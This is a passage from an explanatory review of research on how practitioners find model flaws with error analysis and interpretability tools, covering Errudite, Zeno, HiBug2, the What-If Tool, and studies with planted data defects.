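When the researchers did compare groups with the whole class, fewer hypotheses counted as correct. In a small trial with five hypotheses, searching for matching photos in a different way changed the model's measured accuracy on them from 47% to 30%. The main findings held under all the methods the researchers tried, so the comparison between Domino and random errors is more trustworthy than any single percentage. Practitioners avoid this problem if their data already has a column for the feature, because the software can select the whole group.

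### What the 35% means for reading cases

The random-error condition is the closest of the three to opening misclassified cases one after another, as a practitioner would. About a third of the hypotheses that people formed this way and the researchers could test described a real weakness of the required size.

Users of an inspection tool might do better than these participants, who saw only fixed grids of photos. The participants couldn't change an image and run the model again, find a similar photo that the model got right, or look up more examples. Several asked for more photos than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to retrieve others to see "how good my label (hypothesis) was". They also had to write a hypothesis for every slice, even when they saw no pattern, whereas a practitioner can keep looking at examples. And they had no special knowledge of subjects like broccoli or trains, while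 the clinicians who found the problems with the hospital admission model knew their data well.

On the other hand, editing a case shows only how the model responds to that case. A practitioner could edit the cases of ten misjudged renters without learning how many other renters the model got right. The 35% figure is best read as a rough success rate for untested first impressions. If practitioners test their hypotheses and drop the ones that fail, a low rate wastes their time but doesn't lead them to false conclusions.

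### Turning a description into a query

Testing a hypothesis about text is harder because a collection of documents has no column for most of the properties people notice. *Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) surveyed ten papers in which researchers had sorted a language model's errors by hand. The samples ranged from 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total, and contained no correct predictions.

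Their tool, also called Errudite, requires users to write each description as a query that a computer can run on the whole dataset. For example, "long questions" has to become something like "questions of more than 20 words". Queries can refer to parts of a case, such as the question, the correct answer or the model's answer, and to properties such as length, part of speech, or whether a phrase names a person or a date.

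Wu and colleagues demonstrated it on BiDAF, a model that answers questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph of Wikipedia. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, BiDAF named John Debney, who had arranged the music in 1996, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten experts in their user study independently suggested that such errors occurred because BiDAF correctly looked for a person, but other people mentioned in the paragraph easily led it to the wrong answer.

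A query found 192 errors that fitted this description, or 5.7% of all the model's errors. The tool also counted the correct answers, which are needed to judge whether these errors confirm a systematic flaw.

| Questions | Answered exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a name, date, number or similar | 80% |
| The same, with another phrase of that type in the paragraph | 79% |
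| The same, and the model's answer is of the right type | 88% |

BiDAF scored 79% on questions with a possible distractor, 11 points higher than its 68% on questions in general. A fairer comparison is with its 80% on all questions whose answers are names, dates or numbers, and here the distractors make almost no difference. Wu and colleagues also cite the 88%, but this overstates the model's accuracy. The last condition requires the model's answer to be of the right type, which every correct answer is, so it removes only errors. A practitioner should therefore define the group by the input alone. After building similar groups, the experts who had believed in the distractor explanation rejected or revised it.

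### Testing the cause by rewriting cases

It was still unclear whether distractors had caused the 192 errors. Errudite can apply one edit to every case in a group, so Wu and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer in each paragraph with a meaningless symbol and ran the model again. BiDAF then answered 91 of the 192 questions correctly, including the one about the theme, where the symbol had replaced John Debney's name. In 56 cases it switched to another wrong answer, usually of the same type, and in the other 45 it chose the same stretch of text, which now contained the symbol.

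These results don't contradict the table, because the performance gap reflects how often the model fails on a group, while the edit helps explain why it failed on these cases. A distractor can cause a particular mistake even if questions with distractors are no harder on average, just as rain can cause a crash in a town where rain doesn't raise the accident rate.

The edit is not conclusive, however. BiDAF has to choose some phrase, so removing its first choice makes it choose another, which will sometimes be correct whatever caused the original mistake. One way to check would be to remove wrong answers of a different type from other errors and see how often the model then answers correctly. If it did so about half the time there too, the type of distractor would not explain the improvement.

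### Experts who thought they agreed

Wu and colleagues also tested whether experts could reproduce someone else's error analysis. BiDAF's creators had read 50 of its errors and classed some as having imprecise answer boundaries, meaning the answer included a few words too many or too few. The ten experts, who had each built at least one model of this kind, read the description of this category and wrote a query to capture it.

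The experts were very confident that they had succeeded, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. But their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One expert accepted answers that were off by up to two words at each end, which covered 22.1% of the errors. Another required a high overlap in wording with the correct answer, regardless of its position in the text, which covered 13.8%. Both are reasonable readings of "imprecise". A claim that a third of a model's errors have imprecise boundaries therefore means little without the rule used to identify them.

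In the second part of the study, the experts explored the model freely and reported about two findings each. They rated their confidence in these findings 4.0 out of 5, but the researchers didn't check the findings independently. One expert wanted to confirm that BiDAF often goes wrong when a sentence without the answer shares many words with the question, and found that such cases made up about 18% of the errors. Like the count of 192 distracted answers, this figure alone leaves out how often BiDAF gets such questions right.

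The experts rated queries as much more useful (4.8) than rewrite rules (3.6), and a few worried that an edit might have unintended side effects.

### Keeping a hypothesis as a test

A hypothesis about a model may stop being true when the model is updated. All 18 practitioners interviewed for *Zeno* regularly updated their models. One team had to change its speech transcription service because the old one stopped picking up filler words such as "um" after an update the team didn't control.

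Zeno, the tool that Cabrera and colleagues built after these interviews, lets a team save a slice with an expected result. In their toy example, a classifier of cats and dogs is less accurate on dogs with pointy ears, so the user creates a test that fails if accuracy on those dogs is below 70%. The team can run this test on every new model. A programmer can write Python functions that compute new properties of the data, such as an image's brightness, and colleagues who don't program can use those properties to define slices. The What-If Tool's slices, by contrast, rely on features already in the data.

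In four case studies, practitioners used Zeno on their own models, repeated analyses they had done by hand, and found new failures. This evidence has the same limits as the case studies of Prospector and the What-If Tool. Tests also accumulate, and one interviewed engineer said the team's test set had grown so large that it became "super hard to make progress" if a new model was allowed fewer than five failures.

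A confirmed hypothesis can also help the people who use the model. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some had the same help plus a note on the AI's accuracy whenever a case belonged to one of two groups on which it did badly. The notes could make people more accurate, because people corrected the AI more often in those groups and relied on it more elsewhere. The benefit depended on whether people could do better than the AI once they knew it was likely to be wrong. All the notes described real weaknesses, and a note based on a false hypothesis would presumably lead people to override correct predictions.

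### Letting software propose the groups

Errudite can test a hypothesis only after somebody has thought of it. For text, *iSEA* (2022) instead automatically extracts groups with many errors, which users can treat as initial hypotheses. For tables, programs such as Slice Finder and SliceLine search combinations of feature values for groups on which the model does badly.

Images have no such values to search. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) divide the methods for images into two families. The older "slice-then-tag" methods, including Domino, cluster the failures and then describe each cluster. This can produce clusters whose images have nothing in common, and nonsensical automatic descriptions such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". "Tag-then-slice" methods first have an AI model tag every image with attributes such as the background, the lighting or the object's pose, then search the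 tags like columns in a table.

Tags help considerably with hypothesis testing because they apply to correctly classified images as well as errors. Each group therefore has a description and an accuracy measured on all its images in the dataset, and nobody has to guess what 20 failures have in common. The accuracy is only as reliable as the tags, though. If the tagging model misses snow in dark photos, the accuracy for snow will be wrong.

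The main difficulty is the number of combinations. Twenty attributes with five tags each give 142,500 combinations of three. HiBug2 makes the search manageable by dropping any group with fewer than ten images. Adding a tag can never make a group larger, so if only eight photos show snow at night, the program can skip every combination that includes both. Chen and colleagues report that their search was 510 times faster than checking every combination. HiBug2 then discards groups on which the model does better than on the broader group they came from, since the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

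A search this wide will find weak groups even where there are none. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image. In a group of ten images, the chance of three or more errors is 7%. Of 1,000 such groups, about 70 would seem at least 20 points less accurate than the model is overall, and their descriptions would still be clear. Chen and colleagues found about 500 weak groups when they used CLIP as an image classifier. They note that results for larger groups are more likely to hold on new data. A practitioner who wants to act on a small group should first collect new images that fit the description and measure the accuracy again.

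HiBug2 also predicts which combinations missing from the dataset the model would get wrong. In the paper's experiments, performance on the predicted groups was up to 64.6% lower. That figure is the largest drop, so it doesn't show how often such predictions are right.

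## What data scientists find and miss when the flaws are known

The feature that never reached the production model and the swapped health measurements were real bugs that nobody had noticed until someone used the What-If Tool. But these reports, like the diabetes study of Prospector, don't show how often people miss flaws, because someone who notices nothing has nothing to report. Researchers can count the misses if they plant the flaws themselves.

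### What success stories leave out

Wexler and colleagues describe three successes with the What-If Tool, but they don't say how many people used it to look for problems and found none, so we can't estimate how often it succeeds.

The stories also don't compare the tool with other methods. The researcher who found the missing feature might have found it just as quickly by comparing the model's inputs in production with those in its training data, which takes a few lines of code. The bug had gone unnoticed for some time, so the tool deserves some credit. But anyone who knew how the model should behave might have found the bug by taking a fresh look at the model.

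The team's user research doesn't fill these gaps, because its purpose was to improve the design. Participants inside Google connected a prototype to their own models, explored those models while thinking aloud, used the prototype at work for two to three weeks, and then gave an interview. At the later workshops, the designers watched the novices work, answered questions from the Harvard audience, and sent surveys afterwards.

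This taught the designers a lot about what confused people. For example, moving a threshold originally rearranged the points in a chart immediately, which is usually considered good design. Users disliked the constant changes, so the team removed the chart from that view. But the team didn't plant flaws, give a second group another method for comparison, or check whether participants drew correct conclusions about their models. Wexler and colleagues can fairly claim that the tool has uncovered "nontrivial, long-lived bugs", but nobody knows how many such bugs its users overlooked.

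### Six problems in the Census data

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted problems in the Census income data that the What-If Tool's designers use for their demonstration. They chose the problems by asking six data scientists what commonly went wrong in their work. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then each received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, a trained model and an explanation tool. They explored freely, then answered ten questions, six of them about the planted problems.

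Five participants used SHAP, which divides the credit for each prediction among the features. The other six used a generalized additive model, which predicts by summing curves and is the type of model Gamut displays. Both tools chart each feature's importance, its effect across its range, and the reasons for single predictions. Unlike the What-If Tool and Prospector, neither is built around editing cases, so the results apply to those two tools only by analogy.

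| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary bins | Replaced weekly hours with four bins: 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and 90+ | 3 of 11 |
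| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 problems each, though the counts in the table give 2.6. Both figures overstate how well participants did, because the question about data from 1994 almost gives the answer away, and the last problem was a task that people had to recognize as impractical. The first four problems were defects in the data, which participants noticed 11 times out of a possible 44, or 25%.

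The scoring was generous too, since participants got credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. The questions also pointed to the affected features, whereas someone exploring alone would first have to think of looking at age or type of employer. But 11 people are too few for a precise estimate. Four out of 11 is consistent with a true rate from 11% to 69%, and one out of 11 with any rate up to 41%.

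The question about 20 misclassified people is the closest to reading errors one at a time. Most participants realised that they couldn't improve the model effectively from so few cases. This was the only question on which participants' average confidence fell below 5 on a scale from 1 to 7.

### A spike that seemed to make sense

The false ages are the same kind of flaw as the filled-in glucose values that analysts found with Prospector. The What-If Tool's demonstration used a sample of 500 people, 115 of them high earners, so the same change would give about 11 of the high earners a false age of 38. Suppose 12 people in the sample really were 38 and four of them were high earners. The share of high earners at that age would jump from 33% to 65% (15 of 23), while the shares at 37 and 39 would hardly change. A model trained on such data learns the jump, and its curve for age spikes at that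 single year.

Participants could see this curve when they answered the question about age and income. One noticed the peak and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" The averages were bound to agree because they came from the same altered data, in which high earners were unusually common among the people recorded as 38.

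The dip in the glucose curve contradicted what the analysts expected, whereas a reason why people in their late thirties earn well is easier to make up. Explaining why 38-year-olds should differ from both 37- and 39-year-olds is much harder, but a participant has to stop and ask about that difference.

Participants were generally confident even though they missed most of the defects. On the same 7-point scale, they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because other people did. One didn't fully understand SHAP values but assumed that such a popular tool showed them for a reason. Two other participants largely stopped using the tools because the charts explained less than they had hoped.

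### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning, who saw charts of the same data and models but couldn't run any code. For about half of them, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important, and vice versa. Anyone who compared these charts with what they knew about income should have found them odd.

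People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they paid some attention to the content. But they were no less confident in the explanations, no more likely to voice suspicions, and no less willing to deploy the model. One participant wrote that a person's education, full-time job, marriage and race together indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

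Across all the groups, 18.3% of people thought the model wasn't ready for use and 14.2% were neutral. About two thirds thought it was ready, even though its data contained all the planted defects. Many of them based this on intuition or on good performance figures. Both models were about 90% accurate, but the researchers had measured this on the altered dataset, so the defects didn't show up in the figure.

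Most people also misunderstood what the charts measured. For charts explaining a single prediction, only 5.6% could accurately describe the scores on the axis, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. Many mistook the scores for the model's predictions. This mistake may be less common with the What-If Tool, whose curves show the model's predictions.

### A controlled test of the What-If Tool

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, tested the What-If Tool directly. They randomly assigned 119 machine-learning practitioners to five groups, each with different software for exploring the Census data and a model. The control group had no explanation tool, only a code notebook with optional hints. Two groups saw fixed charts, and two used interactive tools. Everyone answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model.

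| Software | People | Correct answers | Minutes taken | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation tool | 25 | 59.2% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| Charts of an additive model | 24 | 44.2% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 25 | 42.4% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 22 | 40.9% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool | 23 | 41.7% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The control group was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. Kaur and colleagues explain this with "bounded rationality", Herbert Simon's idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. People answered just as quickly and inaccurately with interactive tools as with fixed charts, although the researchers had expected the charts to encourage settling and the interactive tools to discourage it. People also found the interactive tools more work to use. One user of the What-If Tool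 called its interface "extremely burdensome to navigate".

Users of the What-If Tool scored about as well as they would have by guessing. They gave 48 correct answers out of 115, and random guesses would have given 46 on average, since each question had five options and the researchers counted two of them as correct. This doesn't prove that the users guessed, because the researchers had designed some of the wrong options to look plausible, but they showed almost no sign of having learned anything from the tool.

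Two of the five questions were why the model had misclassified a certain person and which change to a person's features would reverse the prediction. The What-If Tool should be good for both, since users can edit the features and see the new score within seconds. The published scores combine all five questions, so the tool may have helped with these two even if the scores don't show it.

The accuracy score also doesn't measure whether people noticed the flaws in the data, which again included false ages of 38 and the duplicated education feature. Participants separately rated how likely the data was to contain such errors. Those who answered more questions correctly tended to think errors were more likely (a correlation of 0.30) and to be less confident in their own answers (−0.25). These correlations don't show whether doubt led to better answers.

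Participants received $25 however well they did, and had no stake in the model, which somebody else had trained on familiar public data. The control group also spent nearly five times as long on the questions as the others, so part of its advantage may come from the extra time. The tools may still be at fault, because people in the other groups were free to take longer and chose not to. But someone who has to fix a model at work has a reason to keep looking. The researcher who found the missing feature knew the model and had a firm expectation, which the curve contradicted. The experiment is better evidence of how people do when they first use the What-If Tool than of what a motivated user can do after a month.

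### Whether experience helps

In the 2020 survey, people with more years of machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. Experience made less difference in the 2024 experiment. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were less likely to pick the wrong answer that looked most obvious in a chart, but experience explained only about 9% of the variation in how often people picked it. Experience also didn't stop them from settling for a plausible answer in general.

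Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP to explore a model that predicts which Titanic passengers survived. On ten questions about the model's outputs, the novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%. The gap is less than one question and could easily have arisen by chance in such small groups. The study suggests that experts don't have a large advantage at this task, but it gives no reason to think that novices are better.

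Experts started from the purpose of the data, formed hypotheses, and skimmed the charts for what they needed. Novices studied every chart closely and assumed that SHAP described the model accurately, which probably helped them on questions about SHAP's charts but would leave them vulnerable to a misleading chart. When a chart showed a possible bias, several experts blamed SHAP and trusted it less, although the bias came from the data or the model. Only two recognized that the chart was working as intended when it revealed the bias.

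The word "expert" needs some caution, since everyone in the study was between 21 and 30. Naqvi and colleagues classified people mainly by their scores on a test of AI knowledge. Their first call brought in 400 people with high scores, but in interviews most of them knew much less than their scores implied and used generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded this round and recruited again through professional groups and personal contacts.

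That experience raises doubts about other studies that recruit practitioners online, as Kaur and colleagues did in 2024. Unqualified participants could have lowered the scores in their experiment, but random assignment should have spread them across all five groups, so they don't easily explain why the control group did better.

Experience in a job may not give people lasting skill with explanation tools. *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with methods for explaining models. After testing early designs with seven practitioners, the researchers described the self-reported experts as "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular training.

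### Noticing that a prediction is wrong

Inspecting cases also depends on the simpler ability to notice when a model's prediction for a single case can't be right. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether seeing how a model works makes this easier. Across four experiments, 3,800 people without special training estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model.

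In the first experiment, some participants could see the model's formula, which multiplied each feature by a fixed weight and added up the results. Others saw the predictions but not the formula. The formula used either two features or eight, but everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the predictions were identical in every version. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

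After some practice, participants priced 12 apartments. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model valued them far too highly. Seeing a formula with two features helped people predict the model's prices. But people who could see the formula were less likely to correct the two inflated prices than people who couldn't.

The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note about an apartment's unusual combination of features. With the note, people who saw the formula did about as well as everyone else.

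These participants weren't developers looking for flaws, and the model's formula differs from a panel of scores and curves. But the What-If Tool fills a screen with feature values, charts and controls, and the practitioners who complained about the tool described a similar overload. The experiments suggest two simple precautions. A practitioner can write down what the prediction ought to be before looking at it, and the software can mark cases with rare combinations of values.

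### Cues that nobody suspects

A model can learn a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the right answer only by accident, as the image classifier from the AdaVision study seems to have done with kitchen countertops and microwaves. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) deliberately created models with this problem and three others: wrong labels in the training data, internal weights that the researchers had reset, and test cases unlike the training data. They then asked 54 people to identify the defective models using attributions, and the participants struggled to diagnose the errors.

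In that study, the researchers knew which cue to look for when they judged the explanations. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested the harder case in which the user doesn't know the cue. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues such as blur that aren't distinct objects in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues point out that earlier successes often involved cues that somebody already knew about or suspected.

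If this is right, explanations are better for checking a suspicion than for raising one. Editing a case has the same limitation, since the practitioner has to decide what to change. Someone who suspects that the countertop affects the prediction can replace it and rerun the model, but they won't try sharpening the image if they have never thought of blur. Searching for the nearest counterfactual depends less on prior suspicion, and the MIT students came across the police officers this way, but it can only show differences that the dataset records.

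*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative result, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation detects that a model relies on such cues. But detection by this measure is not the same as a useful warning, because a statistical method can pick up differences in explanations that are too subtle for a person to see. Practitioners also usually have just one model, with no sound version to compare.

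### Finding flaws that aren't there

Explanations can also raise false alarms. In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues found that some explanations indicated a spurious cue in models that had not learned one. The planted-flaw study with 11 data scientists couldn't measure this kind of mistake. Participants earned credit for suspecting the planted problems but lost none for suspecting sound features, so someone who distrusted everything would have had a perfect score.

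False alarms become more likely as people look at more charts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a practitioner looks through 40 curves and each sound one has a 5% chance of looking odd because of noise in the data. The practitioner would see two false alarms on average, and would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one. If the model also has one real flaw, and the practitioner has a 4-in-11 chance of noticing it, as the participants did with the false ages, then only about 15% of the oddities noticed will be real flaws.

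That share is lower than in Johnson and colleagues' experiment, where people looked at errors and about a third of their testable hypotheses were correct. The exact share depends on how many charts people look at and how easily they become suspicious. If they were less suspicious, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real flaws, and they already miss many.

A practitioner can remove most chance findings by setting aside some cases before exploring the data, then checking each finding on those cases. This wouldn't have exposed the false ages, however. If 10% of the high earners in the whole dataset have a false age of 38, the spike at 38 also appears in the cases set aside. Because the pattern is real, someone has to ask how the ages got into the data to learn that its obvious interpretation is wrong.

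### How practitioners inspect cases at work

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that model builders often test a model by reasoning about individual cases. They put together cases on which the model should behave in a known way and look for "edge cases", where it is uncertain or might behave unexpectedly. Builders often use this approach to understand black-box models, although Hong and colleagues describe it as "limited in scope and completeness".

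Many practitioners had tried SHAP and LIME but often felt uneasy about them. One found that LIME gave very different results each time, depending on the random numbers it used. SHAP was more consistent, but the practitioner still saw its output as only an estimate. Others wanted better ways to find the root cause of a problem, which may be outside the model. When one lead data scientist asked a colleague to check a model's settings, the colleague said to reuse those from last time. The lead data scientist then couldn't tell whether a later fault came from the model or from the system around it.

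These practitioners seldom worked alone. Model builders usually chose their test cases with people Hong and colleagues call "model breakers", the doctors, business analysts, product managers and auditors who check whether a model behaves sensibly, often without knowing much about machine learning. In the experiments with planted flaws, each data scientist had a public dataset and nobody to ask. A colleague who had collected the Census data would probably have recognized 38 as the average age, and might have known that somebody had filled it in.
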